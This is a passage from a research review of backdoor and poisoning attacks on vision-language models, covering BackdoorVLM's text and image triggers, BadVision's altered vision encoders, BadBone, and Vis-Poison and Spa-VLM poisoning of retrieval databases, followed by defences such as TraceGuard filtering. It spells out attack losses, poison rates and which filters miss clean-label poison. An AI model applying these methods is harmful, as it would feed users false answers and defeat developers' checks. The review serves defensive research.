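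It is less clear that VLMs favour text as such. *Words or Vision* (2025) reported "blind faith in text": models tended to follow a written passage when it contradicted the picture, and open models did so more than proprietary ones. But *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) found that the preference shifted when researchers blurred the picture or added errors to the text, and attributed it largely to the text having been the stronger evidence. The same could be true of triggers. An unusual word gives the language model the same input every time, while a patch reaches it as part of the encoder's vectors for the photo. On LLaVA, the blended picture, a much stronger visual signal than the patch, nearly matched text.

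An additional experiment in *BackdoorVLM* suggests that training can reduce the imbalance between text and image triggers. The researchers added training examples that contained only the word or only the patch and had a normal response. For one combined attack, VL-Trojan, LLaVA's refusals in response to the text alone fell from 100% to 9.3%, while both triggers together still worked 98.8% of the time, so that model had learned to use the image. The simplest combined attack changed much less, and the word alone still produced a refusal 79.1% of the time. The researchers emphasise that text alone remained much more effective than the image alone, but VL-Trojan's result shows that a two-part trigger is possible.

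### Who would put the trigger in the prompt?

A text trigger works only if it is in the prompt. Users normally write their own prompts, and someone asking about a holiday photo would not add one of the benchmark's unusual words by accident. A backdoor with a 100% success rate works whenever its trigger word is in the prompt, but that might never happen in ordinary use.

An attacker could get round this by choosing words that people type anyway, such as the "cool" in Braun and colleagues' attack. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) uses the term "benign trigger" for a condition that can occur in ordinary requests and doesn't look suspicious. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), a study of text models, gives "please answer precisely" as an example. The phrase also determines the victims, since words about checking out of an online shop would mostly affect shopping assistants.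 But a common phrase makes the backdoor easier to discover.

Someone other than the user may also write part of the prompt. An app developer usually adds standing instructions to each request, and an assistant may read a web page or document along with the photo. Anyone who controlled that text could insert the trigger without the user seeing it. *BackdoorVLM* put its text triggers in the questions and didn't test these other routes.

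Image triggers need less cooperation from the user than text triggers, because the user may upload somebody else's picture. For example, a seller could post a product photo with a second picture faintly blended into it, and anyone who asked a poisoned assistant about the photo would set off the backdoor. The 64.3% refusal rate for blended pictures on Qwen may therefore matter more to ordinary users than the 100% rate for unusual words. The trigger that replaces the whole photo is less of a threat, because it affects only people who upload that particular picture.

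### More poison, and other parts of the model

The image patch failed only because there was too little poison. Raising the poison rate to about 5% (1,000 examples) increased the patch's success rate on LLaVA from 0.0% to 99.0% for refusal, from 0.0% to 98.3% for injection, from 17.1% to 71.7% for concept substitution and from 0.6% to 65.4% for perceptual hijack. LLaVA had also resisted the wave pattern at the lower poison rate, but at the higher rate the pattern reached 98.8% for refusal. The extra poison also made the backdoor more selective. When the patch was the trigger, false "banana" answers to ordinary car questions fell from 11.2% to 0.1%.

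With a jump this large, an attack's failure at one poison rate is weak evidence that it would fail at a slightly higher one. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing*, found an even sharper threshold in distillation, where a "student" model learns from a "teacher". Their student wrote its own answers and learned to match the word probabilities supplied by a backdoored teacher. When both were 7-billion-parameter LLaVA models, the student never gave the planted refusal if 5% or fewer of its training images carried the trigger. At 7.5%, it gave the refusal for 3.9% of triggered test images, and at 10%, for 99.1%. Its scores on ordinary captions barely changed.

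The threshold varies with the teacher model, so a developer could not rely on a fixed value. With a 13-billion-parameter teacher, the same student's rate stayed at zero up to 10% and reached 99.4% at 12.5%. These rates are not comparable with those in *BackdoorVLM*, because its poisoned examples contained the refusal, while the training data for Fu and colleagues' students contained no refusals.

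The researchers behind *BackdoorVLM* also varied which parts of LLaVA they trained, using the patch at a 5% poison rate.

| Parts trained | Refusal (%) | Injection (%) | Concept substitution (%) | Perceptual hijack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 99.8 | 86.8 | 41.4 | 85.6 |
| Language model | 99.6 | 91.6 | 64.0 | 45.7 |
| Language model and connector | 99.3 | 95.5 | 64.8 | 59.5 |
| All three | 99.9 | 100.0 | 77.1 | 98.4 |
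| Language model and connector, with LoRA | 99.5 | 99.4 | 82.3 | 93.6 |
| All three, with LoRA | 100.0 | 100.0 | 21.1 | 99.9 |

Freezing any one part of the model would not have prevented the refusal backdoor. For the other harms, the most effective part to train depended on the kind of error. Training the vision encoder alone was nearly twice as effective for perceptual hijack as training the language model alone, which makes sense because the hijack replaces all of the model's visual input. Training the language model alone worked better for swapping a single word.

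The model in the last row, at 21.1%, also failed to learn when to use the swap, since it called cars bananas 12.8% of the time without the trigger. Small differences in the table are weak evidence, because the third row's concept-substitution rate is about seven points lower than in the earlier 5% test (64.8% compared with 71.7%), even though the trigger, poison rate and trained parts were the same.

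### What a routine test would have shown

Standard tests of these poisoned models would have raised little concern. LLaVA scored 76.7 on VQAv2 before training and about 75 after nearly all the attacks at the 1% poison rate. The backdoor probably didn't cause that small drop, because the score fell just as much when the patch attack failed completely. Caption scores rose from 106.1 to about 126 for LLaVA and from 37.6 to about 138 for Qwen. The training data included captions from the same collection as the test captions, so the models had probably learned to match their style.

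The "clean" model in these comparisons is the original model, before any of this training. A model trained on only the 20,000 clean examples would have been a better control, because it would separate the effects of the poison from those of the extra training. The choice of control matters less for the success rates with a text trigger, since clean training would not teach a model to respond to an unusual word with a fixed refusal.

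The benchmark covers fine-tuning of two finished models, so its results don't directly apply to poison in pretraining or preference data. The researchers also didn't systematically study whether later training on clean data would remove the backdoors. Larger models might behave differently, and later attack studies have only slightly widened the range of models tested. Guo and colleagues used four small open models, mostly 7B versions, and *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) added the 13B version of LLaVA-1.5 and two small versions of Qwen3-VL.

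## Chat systems that inherit a poisoned vision encoder: BadVision

In *BackdoorVLM*, the models learned each harmful answer from training examples that contained it. An attacker can also corrupt a chat system without writing any false answers, by altering the vision encoder before a developer builds the system around it. Liu and Zhang (February 2025) presented such an attack, BadVision, in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*. It made two chat models describe almost any photo with a hidden trigger as if it were a picture the attacker had chosen.

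### One encoder, many chat systems

A good vision encoder is expensive to train, so most developers download one. LLaVA uses an encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, and MiniGPT-4 uses another public encoder, EVA. Liu and Zhang point out that both projects keep the encoder frozen throughout training to avoid degrading it. Some researchers still adapt models this way. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), for instance, reports experiments that train only the connecting layers of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL. A frozen encoder keeps any fault it already had, and every model built on that copy inherits the fault.

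A BadVision attacker takes a clean public encoder, alters its weights and publishes the result, either alone or inside a finished VLM. The attacker needs a few thousand photos, which don't have to come from the encoder's training data. They don't need to know which language model a developer will attach or what the system will be used for.

BadVision is a training-level attack. Its attacker has to get a developer to use the altered encoder, whereas a Shadowcast attacker only has to get some pictures into the training data. A developer who uses a genuine copy from a trustworthy publisher is therefore safe from BadVision. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) state the same restriction for *BadEncoder*, the earlier attack that served as BadVision's main baseline. Still, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *BackdoorIDS* that the rising cost of training pushes most users towards third-party encoders,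 whose origins are often uncertain.

The attack also requires someone to add the trigger to the photo the user uploads. The trigger is a faint pattern that changes each pixel by at most about 3% of its range.

### Giving every triggered photo the vectors of one picture

BadEncoder targeted image classifiers. The attacker alters an encoder so that it gives any photo with a trigger a vector close to that of a reference picture, such as a photo of a truck. A classifier later trained on this encoder will tend to label every triggered photo "truck".

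BadVision applies the same idea to the much longer output that a chat model reads. Write $f_0$ for the original encoder, $f'$ for the altered one, $x$ for an ordinary photo, $x \oplus \Delta$ for the same photo with the trigger and $x_{\text{tar}}$ for the attacker's target picture. Two of the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_e = -\operatorname{mean}_x \cos\big(f'(x \oplus \Delta),\, f_0(x_{\text{tar}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_u = -\operatorname{mean}_x \cos\big(f'(x),\, f_0(x)\big)$$

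The first loss falls as the encoder's output for triggered photos becomes more like its output for the target picture. The second falls as the vectors for ordinary photos get closer to those the original encoder produces. A third loss trains the altered encoder to respond to other faint patterns as the original does, which helps it evade a detector that searches for unusually sensitive encoders. None of the three losses uses a caption or a language model.

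With the altered CLIP encoder, triggered COCO photos had an average similarity of 0.85 to the target picture, compared with 0.29 with the original encoder. Ordinary photos had a similarity of 0.95 to their original vectors. The change to EVA was less precise, with similarities of 0.76 for triggered photos and 0.88 for ordinary ones.

### A living room described as a cat on a rug

One of the test photos shows a living room with a couch, a coffee table and chairs. MiniGPT-4 described it correctly with the original encoder, and also with the altered encoder when the photo had no trigger. When the trigger was added, the model with the altered encoder wrote that a cat was sitting on a rug, looking up at the camera, with a toy in its paw. Triggered photos of a baseball game, a tennis player, an office desk and a field of crops were also described as showing cats.

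Liu and Zhang tested LLaVA-1.5 with CLIP and MiniGPT-4 with EVA on 10,000 images from five datasets. They counted a caption as a success if it named the main subject of the target picture. BadVision succeeded on 100% of triggered images with LLaVA and on 98% to 99% with MiniGPT-4. In a separate test on 2,000 COCO photos, LLaVA never gave the false description without the trigger.

The control experiment used unaltered encoders and added a similar faint pattern designed to imitate the target. MiniGPT-4 named the target at most 3% of the time, but LLaVA did so for 10% to 53% of images, depending on the dataset. LLaVA's higher figures may be too high, because its caption score fell only from 83.2 to 81.0 on the dataset where it supposedly named the target in 53% of captions. BadVision's success rate is more believable, because caption scores fell almost to zero when the trigger was present.

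The false description can also carry over into later answers. One example uses a photo of traffic stopped at a red light, which a developer's driving assistant might receive. With the original encoder, the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 answered that the driver had to slow down and could not turn left. With the altered encoder and the trigger, it answered that the driver could keep going because the tree-lined road was clear, and that it was safe to turn left. The two false answers were consistent with each other, and a fixed phrase such as VLOOD's could not have adapted to the questions in this way. The example was a conversation about a photograph, not a test of a driving system.

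BadVision makes a model give a false description when an image contains a trigger, whereas Shadowcast does so when an image shows a particular subject. Liu and Zhang compared the two by trying to make LLaVA-1.5 describe unrelated images as a cat on a rug. When they made the Shadowcast poison from photos of random subjects, it worked on only 3.4% of COCO photos. When they made it from photos of golden retrievers, LLaVA described other golden retrievers as the cat 86.0% of the time. This supports Xu and colleagues' finding that Shadowcast can swap closely related concepts.

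### A false description or a loss of sight

Liu and Zhang also built an untargeted version of BadVision, which pushes the vectors of triggered photos away from their normal values without steering them towards a particular picture. This can leave a chat model unable to recognise much in the photo. The table compares LLaVA's scores with each encoder, using CIDEr caption scores for COCO and the percentage of questions answered correctly for VQAv2.

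| Encoder | COCO, ordinary | COCO, triggered | VQAv2, ordinary | VQAv2, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.2 | – | 78.5 | – |
| BadVision, targeted | 86.6 | 1.6 | 78.4 | 35.1 |
| BadVision, untargeted | 95.6 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 0.5 |
| BadEncoder | 3.5 | 3.7 | 37.7 | 38.4 |

Caption scores for triggered photos were close to zero in all three attacks, but the outputs differed greatly. The targeted version produced fluent descriptions of the attacker's picture. The untargeted version often produced fragments such as "The word" or strings of repeated letters, which a user would recognise as a malfunction. Some of its errors were more plausible, such as LLaVA's response that a skier in glasses wasn't wearing any. A low accuracy score therefore isn't enough to show that an attacker controls the model's output.

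The evidence that BadVision corrupts answers to questions is much stronger for LLaVA than for MiniGPT-4. With the targeted backdoor active, LLaVA still answered about 35% of questions correctly on VQAv2 and on a second dataset, GQA. But over a third of these questions called for a yes or no, and it got 54% of those right, little better than guessing. On open-ended questions, its accuracy was 14.73%. MiniGPT-4's VQAv2 score fell only from 29.0 to 25.6 when the trigger was added, but the model did poorly on these questions even without it.

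### Why BadEncoder worked on one chat model and not the other

In the earlier BadEncoder attack, Jia and colleagues altered one of OpenAI's CLIP encoders. Classifiers that used it gave triggered images the attacker's label more than 99% of the time on three datasets, and their accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than two percentage points.

Liu and Zhang adapted BadEncoder to chat models. On MiniGPT-4, it succeeded on 99% to 100% of triggered images, as often as BadVision, but the detector that missed BadVision identified the encoder altered by BadEncoder. On LLaVA, it succeeded on at most 4%, and captions for images without the trigger also became much worse, so a developer would have discarded that encoder before a user saw it.

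Liu and Zhang suggest that the CLIP encoder had too little capacity to learn BadEncoder's backdoor and keep working normally. The difficulty of fooling a chat model probably contributed too. An attacker can fool a classifier by moving a photo's vector to the wrong side of a boundary between labels. A chat model uses far more of the encoder's output, which can run to more than 40,000 numbers, and a rough match may not produce a coherent false scene. But Jia and colleagues had altered a CLIP encoder without breaking it, so a more carefully tuned adaptation of BadEncoder might have done better.

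### Whether later training removes the fault

If a developer freezes the altered encoder and trains only the parts above it, there is a good reason to expect the backdoor to survive. Let $h$ stand for whatever connector and language model the developer adds. Because the encoder gives a triggered photo nearly the same vectors as the target picture,

$$h\big(f'(x \oplus \Delta)\big) \approx h\big(f_0(x_{\text{tar}})\big)$$

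As $h$ gets better at describing cats on rugs, it will also more reliably describe a triggered photo of a living room as a cat on a rug. Training on ordinary photos doesn't correct this, because none of them contains the trigger. The argument is approximate, since the two images' vectors are similar but not identical.

Some experiments support the idea that an encoder's backdoor carries over to models built on it. When Jia and colleagues used their altered encoders to train new classifiers on clean data, the classifiers still inherited the backdoor. Without any further backdoor training, the BadVision attack also succeeded on 100% of triggered photos when its altered CLIP encoder was used in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, which has a larger language model than the 7-billion-parameter version. However, Liu and Zhang don't report retraining a chat model's connector or language model on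 top of the altered encoder.

Further training the poisoned encoder with three passes through 30,000 clean Flickr images lowered the attack's success rate only from 100% to about 94%. By contrast, one round of clean fine-tuning removed most of the false link between sheep and aeroplanes in CLIP, so a backdoor written directly into the weights may last longer than one learned from mismatched captions. However, 30,000 images is a small training set by current standards, and it's unclear whether the backdoor would survive the joint training that large developers now do.

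Changes to the photo may be a bigger obstacle. Liu and Zhang found that the changes an image goes through as it spreads online can destroy the trigger, and they left open how to design a more durable one.

A shared language model can pass on faults too. In *Under the Skin*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with VLMs that already had a backdoor with a text trigger, then altered images until the vectors reaching the language model resembled those of the trigger word. The images set off the backdoor even though the vision encoder was clean and the user's question was harmless. The attack isn't easy, since it requires the model's weights and knowledge of the original trigger, but it shows that checking the encoder alone would not make a system safe.

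### A backdoor that waits for the user's own training

With BadVision, the fault is active as soon as someone downloads the encoder. In *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, a backdoor hidden in an image classifier stays inactive until the user adapts the model through visual prompt learning. This method leaves the model unchanged and trains a pattern of pixels, such as a border, to add to every image. Beforehand, the attacker repeatedly simulates the user's training and adjusts the model so that the backdoor responds only when both the learned pattern and the trigger are present.

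On ResNet50, one of three classifiers tested, the adapted model gave triggered images the attacker's label 96.92% to 99.19% of the time, depending on the dataset. A clean model did so 10.68% to 22.96% of the time. Before adaptation, the backdoored model gave the attacker's label to 0.10% of triggered images, the same as a clean one. Someone who downloaded the model could therefore test it with the exact trigger before adapting it and find nothing wrong.

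The attacker has to know roughly what the user will do with the model. Yang and colleagues prepared the backdoor on photos of faces, then adapted the model to recognise ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The trigger still worked 79.26% of the time, but accuracy on ordinary images was only 11.50%, which the user would have noticed. The attack also works best if the user follows the provider's instructions for matching the model's old labels to the new ones.

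BadBone has not been shown to affect generated text, and its designers left CLIP to future work. According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, there is no record of the attack in deployed systems. If someone adapted BadBone to chat models, testing an encoder before building on it would protect less well than it does against BadVision.

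### From a corrupted encoder back to poisoned data

The experiments with poisoned CLIP models showed wrong rankings and labels, but did not establish whether a corrupted image representation could still affect the output after passing through the connector and language model. BadVision gives direct evidence that it can. Liu and Zhang changed only the encoder, and the rest of the system turned the corrupted vectors into fluent but false descriptions.

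Liu and Zhang also tested whether an attacker could get the same result by adding bad examples to CLIP's training data. They tried two data-poisoning attacks, including Carlini and Terzis's, on two smaller CLIP encoders. The average similarity between triggered photos and the target picture rose by at most about 0.03, compared with more than 0.5 for BadVision on LLaVA's encoder. They give two reasons for the difference. CLIP's training matches images with captions using short vectors, of 512 numbers for example, which lose much of the target picture's detail. The attacker also can't predict exactly what vectors the trigger will produce after training. Causing a cruder error, such as calling an aeroplane a sheep, might need much less control, but they didn't test this by connecting the poisoned encoders to a chat model.

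## False answers from poisoned images in a retrieval database: Vis-Poison

The attacks described so far change a model, directly or through its training data. A system that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can give false answers even if every model in it is clean, because an attacker may be able to add entries to its database. In August 2026, Liang and colleagues showed that one edited photo per question is often enough to cause a false answer. Their attack, Vis-Poison, puts the falsehood in the picture and leaves captions and metadata unchanged.

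### How a system answers from stored pictures

The operator's software computes a vector for each stored picture in advance. When a user asks a question, the software finds the pictures whose vectors best match the question's vector and passes them to a VLM, which writes the answer.

Liang and colleagues tested two common ways of matching questions with pictures. In caption-based retrieval, a VLM first writes a caption $c$ for each picture $I$, and a text encoder $E_t$ compares the caption with the question $q$. In shared-embedding retrieval, an image encoder $E_v$ computes a vector directly from the picture, as in a CLIP search. The two similarity scores are

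$$S_{\text{caption}}(q, I) = \operatorname{sim}\big(E_t(q), E_t(c)\big), \qquad S_{\text{shared}}(q, I) = \operatorname{sim}\big(E_t(q), E_v(I)\big)$$

In both designs, the answering model receives only the highest-scoring picture, without its caption, so a false caption could not mislead it directly. The search works properly and returns a picture that shows the subject of the question, whereas a poisoned CLIP model produces wrong rankings.

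### One changed detail in a relevant photo

One test question asks what colour the drainpipes are on the Bull & Stirrup, a pub in Chester. They are red, and the attacker wants the system to answer "black". The attacker finds a real photo of the pub and has a VLM write instructions for changing only the drainpipes. An image editor follows them, and a VLM checks that the edited photo supports the false answer. The attacker then publishes the edited photo where the operator will collect it, or adds it to the database. None of this requires access to the system's encoders, captioner or answering model.

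A caption for this photo will probably mention a pub and a street but not the drainpipes, so the edit doesn't affect the search. The question then directs the answering model's attention to the detail that the attacker changed. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with a photo of a rooster. When they asked Qwen3-VL-4B for a caption, its attention covered the whole picture, but when they asked how many toes a rooster has, its attention concentrated on the feet.

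Like Shadowcast, Vis-Poison needs no trigger, so anyone who asks about the drainpipes can get the false answer.

### Two conditions for a false answer

The test questions came from WebQA, a set of questions that can be answered from particular pictures. Liang and colleagues produced 4,416 usable poisoned photos from 6,046 attempts and tested 1,260 of them. They hid these among everyday photos from COCO or Flickr30k, in databases of up to 30,000 entries. They used four embedding models, one for captions and three for shared embeddings, and tested nine VLMs as captioners. Six VLMs, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered the questions.

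With 30,000 entries, the attack succeeded end to end for 40.16% to 65.40% of questions, depending on the combination of models and the database. Each success required the system to retrieve the poisoned photo (event $R$) and the answering model to give the attacker's answer from it (event $A$):

$$P(\text{success}) = P(R) \times P(A \mid R)$$

In one configuration, the system searched COCO photos with Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B and ranked the poisoned photo first for 84.05% of questions. When shown the poisoned photos directly, GPT-5.4 gave the attacker's answer 70.1% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives about 58.9%, close to the measured end-to-end rate of 58.49%.

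The table repeats this calculation for other configurations, including those with the lowest and highest success rates. Liang and colleagues published only a range of end-to-end rates for each answering model, so the table is based on the assumption that the lowest and highest end-to-end rates occurred with the lowest and highest retrieval rates.

| Answering model, search method and database | Poisoned photo ranked first | False answer when shown the photo | Product | Measured |
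|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus, captions by Llama 4 Scout, COCO | 57.2% | 69.6% | 39.8% | 40.16% |
| GPT-5.4, CLIP, COCO | 66.75% | 70.1% | 46.8% | 47.22% |
| GPT-5.4, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, COCO | 84.05% | 70.1% | 58.9% | 58.49% |
| Kimi-K2.6, captions by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Flickr30k | 88.0% | 73.1% | 64.3% | 65.40% |

The false-answer rates cover all the test photos, including those the system didn't retrieve. Multiplying them by the retrieval rates still gives results close to the measured success rates, so the photos that are easiest to retrieve seem about as convincing as the rest. A defence that halved either the retrieval rate or the false-answer rate would therefore roughly halve the attack's success rate.

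### How hard the retrieval test was

The retrieval rates are probably too high for many real databases, because a COCO photo of a kitchen or a giraffe is unlikely to outrank a poisoned image for a question about a named pub. Liang and colleagues also don't mention adding the unedited originals to the databases, though an attacker who edited a photo from an encyclopedia would be competing with the original. The two versions have very similar vectors. Among 180 pairs, the cosine distance was below 0.2 for 98.9% with shared embeddings and 88.3% with captions. If both versions were in the database, which one ranked first might be close to chance.

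A larger database also makes the poisoned photo less likely to rank first. With COCO photos and captions by GPT-5.4, it ranked first for 89.1% of questions in a database of 1,000 entries, 77.9% in one of 10,000 and 72.0% in one of 30,000. An attacker could add several edited photos for the same question, but Liang and colleagues allowed only one.

### When the model already knew the answer

Liang and colleagues also asked each question without a picture, to test whether the poisoned photos misled models only on questions they couldn't already answer. On average, the six models got 49.3% of the answers right without a picture and 83.6% with the original photo. When a model had answered correctly without a picture, the poisoned photo still led it to the attacker's answer 62.4% of the time.

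The prompt may account for part of that rate, because it instructed the models to answer based on the retrieved image. A model that follows this instruction should report black drainpipes even if it has learned that they are red. But many real systems probably use similar instructions, because operators use RAG to make the model rely on the database.

Changing a colour was the most effective edit, producing the false answer 86.9% of the time. Replacing one object with another worked 83.0% of the time, changing the number of objects 58.0%, and moving something 53.9%. The questions in this dataset are mostly harmless trivia, but in a field guide to mushrooms, a changed colour could make a poisonous species look edible.

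### Spa-VLM: a false text behind a disguised picture

In *Spa-VLM*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked a different kind of system, in which the user sends a photo with the question. The system finds encyclopedia entries with similar pictures, and a reranker sorts their text by relevance. A language model then answers from the top-ranked text.

In one Vis-Poison example, the user uploads a photo of a Boeing aircraft and asks who developed it. The attacker starts with pictures of something else and changes their pixels by up to 5% of the range, until the pictures' vectors resemble those of aircraft photos. The system then retrieves the poisoned entries, whose text names the Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China as the developer, and repeats that answer.

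| | Vis-Poison | Spa-VLM |
|---|---|---|
| How the entry gets retrieved | The photo really shows the subject | Pixel changes imitate photos of the subject |
| What causes the false answer | An edited detail in the photo | False text attached to the picture |
| What the attacker must know | Nothing about the system's models | The retriever and reranker |
| Poisoned entries per question | 1 | 5 |
| Size of the database | Up to 30,000 photos | 100,000 or 2 million articles |
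| End-to-end success | 40.16% to 65.40% | 83% to 87% |

Spa-VLM has the higher success rate, but its attacker knows more about the system and adds more entries. The answering models, Mistral-7B and an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA, read only text, so they couldn't compare the false claim with the user's photo. However, Spa-VLM's databases were far larger than Vis-Poison's and came from Wikipedia, which is closer to what a real service might use.

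Yu and colleagues don't report the chance of retrieving a poisoned entry, so we can't repeat the multiplication. They report that about 85% of the retrieved texts were poisoned, a measure called precision. Other tests show that both conditions matter. An older attack that adds only false text succeeded at most 2% of the time, because the search retrieves entries with similar pictures. When the researchers put the altered pictures and the false texts in separate entries, the success rate was zero.

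They conclude that attacks on a single medium are ineffective against multimodal RAG, but this depends on the design of the system. Vis-Poison changes only pictures, and an attack in *Hidden in the Metadata* (2026) changes only their metadata and succeeds up to 91% of the time. Systems that store document pages as images are vulnerable too. *One Pic is All it Takes* (2025) reports that a single added page could spread false information on a chosen topic. An attacker with access to the models could also use one page to disrupt answers to all kinds of questions.

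### Checks that missed the poison

Liang and colleagues tried two kinds of filter on 180 poisoned photos. TruFor, which detects image forgeries, blocked 3.89%. A check of the captions for malicious instructions and factual errors blocked only 22.78%, because most captions didn't mention the altered detail. The same check blocked every sampled entry from PoisonedEye, an earlier attack that hides instructions in the text.

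Giving the answering model three pictures instead of one reduced false answers from 70.6% to 63.1%. The two extra pictures came from COCO and were probably irrelevant to the question, so the benefit may be larger in a database with several genuine photos of the subject. Spa-VLM's success rate fell from 83% to 65% when the system considered 50 entries instead of five.

Yu and colleagues also tested three defences of their own. Rewording the question and randomly resizing the user's photo made little difference, and removing duplicate texts made none. Resizing was a weak test because it left the altered pictures in the database unchanged.

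A more successful approach protects the retriever. *DSPrompt* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) added a small number of trainable vectors to each layer of the retriever's encoders and trained them against a program that kept generating new poison. This is meant to make the encoders less sensitive to the tiny pixel changes that give an irrelevant picture a high score. Against poison from *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025), a type not used in training, the share of questions for which a poisoned entry ranked first fell from 100% to 18%, and the attack's success rate fell from 60% to 12%.

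The defence might therefore help against Spa-VLM, which relies on such pixel changes. It would probably help much less against Vis-Poison, because the edited photo of the pub is genuinely relevant to a question about the pub. Liu and colleagues tested neither attack.

### Deleting an entry instead of repairing a model

A poisoned database is easier to fix than a poisoned model. Once the operator finds and deletes the false photo of the pub, the system can no longer answer from it, even without retraining. Altered weights need retraining or repair, which may not fully work, as the persistence of BadVision's backdoor showed.

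The operator first has to find the poisoned entry. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for text databases that starts when a user reports a wrong answer. The software retrieves the five texts most relevant to the question, and a language model judges whether each one encourages the reported answer. The software removes those that do and searches again until it has five texts that the model judges harmless. In tests on three attacks and three datasets, the method classified at least 97.4% of the texts correctly.

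The method can also help to tell whether a wrong answer comes from a poisoned database or a faulty model. If the system repeats the wrong answer after the deletions, Zhang and colleagues conclude that poisoned texts didn't cause it. The model may have learned something false, but a poisoned model could also keep giving the wrong answer.

None of these studies adapted the method to images. Adapting it should be possible in principle, because Vis-Poison's construction process already uses a VLM to judge whether a photo supports a given answer. A bigger difficulty is that the method depends on someone noticing the error, and a user who has to ask what colour the drainpipes are is unlikely to notice a wrong answer. Deleting the poisoned photo may also be only a temporary fix, because the photo will return if the operator rebuilds the database from the same websites without blocking or correcting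 its source.

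## Finding poisoned data and repairing poisoned models

A developer can look for poisoned data before training, repair a model afterwards, or check its output during use. Someone who downloads a finished model has only the last two options. Each kind of defence needs different information, and researchers have tested most defences against only some of the harms that poisoning can cause.

### Removing pairs that don't match

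In 2022, Yang and colleagues made sheep queries return images of aeroplanes, then tried to prevent the attack by filtering the training data. They used a separate CLIP model to measure the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between each image and its caption. Distances clustered around 0.75 for clean pairs and 0.85 for poisoned pairs, so they removed every pair above 0.80.

A model fine-tuned on the pairs left after filtering returned aeroplanes for sheep queries even less often than a clean model. The highest-placed aeroplane fell from about 2nd place on average to 49th, and ordinary searches worked almost as well as before. To use the filter, the developer needs a second CLIP model and a sample of human-checked pairs for setting the threshold, but doesn't need to know the attacker's target. However, Yang and colleagues note that the filter works because their poisoned pairs have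 mismatched images and text.

Clean-label poison has no such mismatch. A Shadowcast example pairs what looks like a salad with a caption about salad, so the distance between them is about the same as for a clean pair. The attacker altered the photo's pixels to make the target model's encoder represent it as a burger, but those changes may affect the filter's encoder less. Real captions are also often vague or partly wrong, so the altered photo may match its caption better than many clean photos match theirs. A threshold strict enough to catch it would discard a lot of good data.

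Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *TraceGuard* that a filter based on CLIP similarity removed 99.68% of the poison from Yang and colleagues' search attack but none from Shadowcast. VDC, which uses a VLM to check whether the text fits the image, removed only 14% of the Shadowcast poison and discarded 23% of the clean examples.

### Comparing examples across a whole dataset

Li and colleagues base their own filter, TraceGuard, on the idea that the effects of poisoned examples must add up, because a few of them have to change a model that also trains on thousands of clean ones. An attacker can make each example look ordinary, but can't remove their combined effect without weakening the attack.

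Suppose the attack succeeds if it raises some measure of the attacker's desired behaviour by at least $\kappa$. Let $\epsilon$ be the poison rate and $\mathcal{Z}$ the set of patterns that poisoned examples share, such as a trigger or a link between burgers and health. If $I(z)$ is the contribution of the examples with pattern $z$, relative to the poison rate, then

$$\max_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} I(z) \ge \frac{\kappa - |R|}{\epsilon\,|\mathcal{Z}|}$$

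$R$ covers the effects this approximation leaves out, and the formula assumes they are too small to make the attack succeed on their own. The right-hand side grows as $\epsilon$ shrinks, so an attacker who uses less poison needs at least one pattern with a stronger effect.

A developer can't measure $I(z)$ before training, so TraceGuard uses a public CLIP model to look for signs of it in the data. One of its six measurements, neighbour disagreement, follows two routes from each example. One route goes to examples with similar images, and from there to examples with similar texts. The other takes these steps in the opposite order. If $P_x$ and $P_y$ contain the weights for moving from each example to its 10 nearest neighbours by image and by text, the measurement for example $i$ is

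$$D(i) = \big\| (P_x P_y)_i - (P_y P_x)_i \big\|_2$$

For a clean burger photo, starting with either the image or the text should lead mostly to other burgers. For a salad photo disguised as a burger, starting with the image may lead to burgers and starting with the text to salads, which makes $D(i)$ large.

Li and colleagues compared measurements for detecting poisoned data, setting each threshold to flag 5% of clean examples. Neighbour disagreement detected 90% of Shadowcast's poison, while CLIP similarity detected 2%. Neighbour disagreement detected only 9% of the poison from a backdoor triggered by a word, but measuring how often phrases recur in the dataset detected all of it.

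Because no single measurement exposes every attack, TraceGuard combines the six measurements into five rankings and counts how many of these rankings place each example in the top 10%. It looks for a group of examples with clearly higher counts than the rest, refines the group using shared unusual phrases or sharp gaps in the measurements, and removes it. The size of the group depends on the data, so the developer doesn't need to know the poison rate, the trigger or the target.

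The table shows how much poison three filters removed in 6 of the 19 attacks that Li and colleagues tested. MP-Nav resembles Shadowcast but chooses the concepts and examples that make the poison most effective.

| Attack | CLIP similarity | VDC | TraceGuard | Clean examples TraceGuard removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' search attack | 99.68% | 99.20% | 99.52% | 4.71% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 93.67% | 93.78% | 91.33% | 4.14% |
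| Shadowcast | 0.00% | 14.00% | 100.00% | 7.39% |
| MP-Nav | 0.00% | 0.00% | 100.00% | 4.45% |
| TrojVLM | 6.64% | 18.36% | 100.00% | 0.00% |
| CBV | 7.60% | 8.00% | 90.00% | 5.79% |

Across all 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The TrojVLM result is less useful in practice because the attacker in TrojVLM trains the model and has no reason to hand over the data.

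The filter was tested on two attacks, Shadowcast and MP-Nav, that produce false answers without a trigger. Filtering the training data cut MP-Nav's success rate from 94.33% to 0.67%. It cut Shadowcast's from 97.2%, the rate in Li and colleagues' reproduction, to 10% or less.

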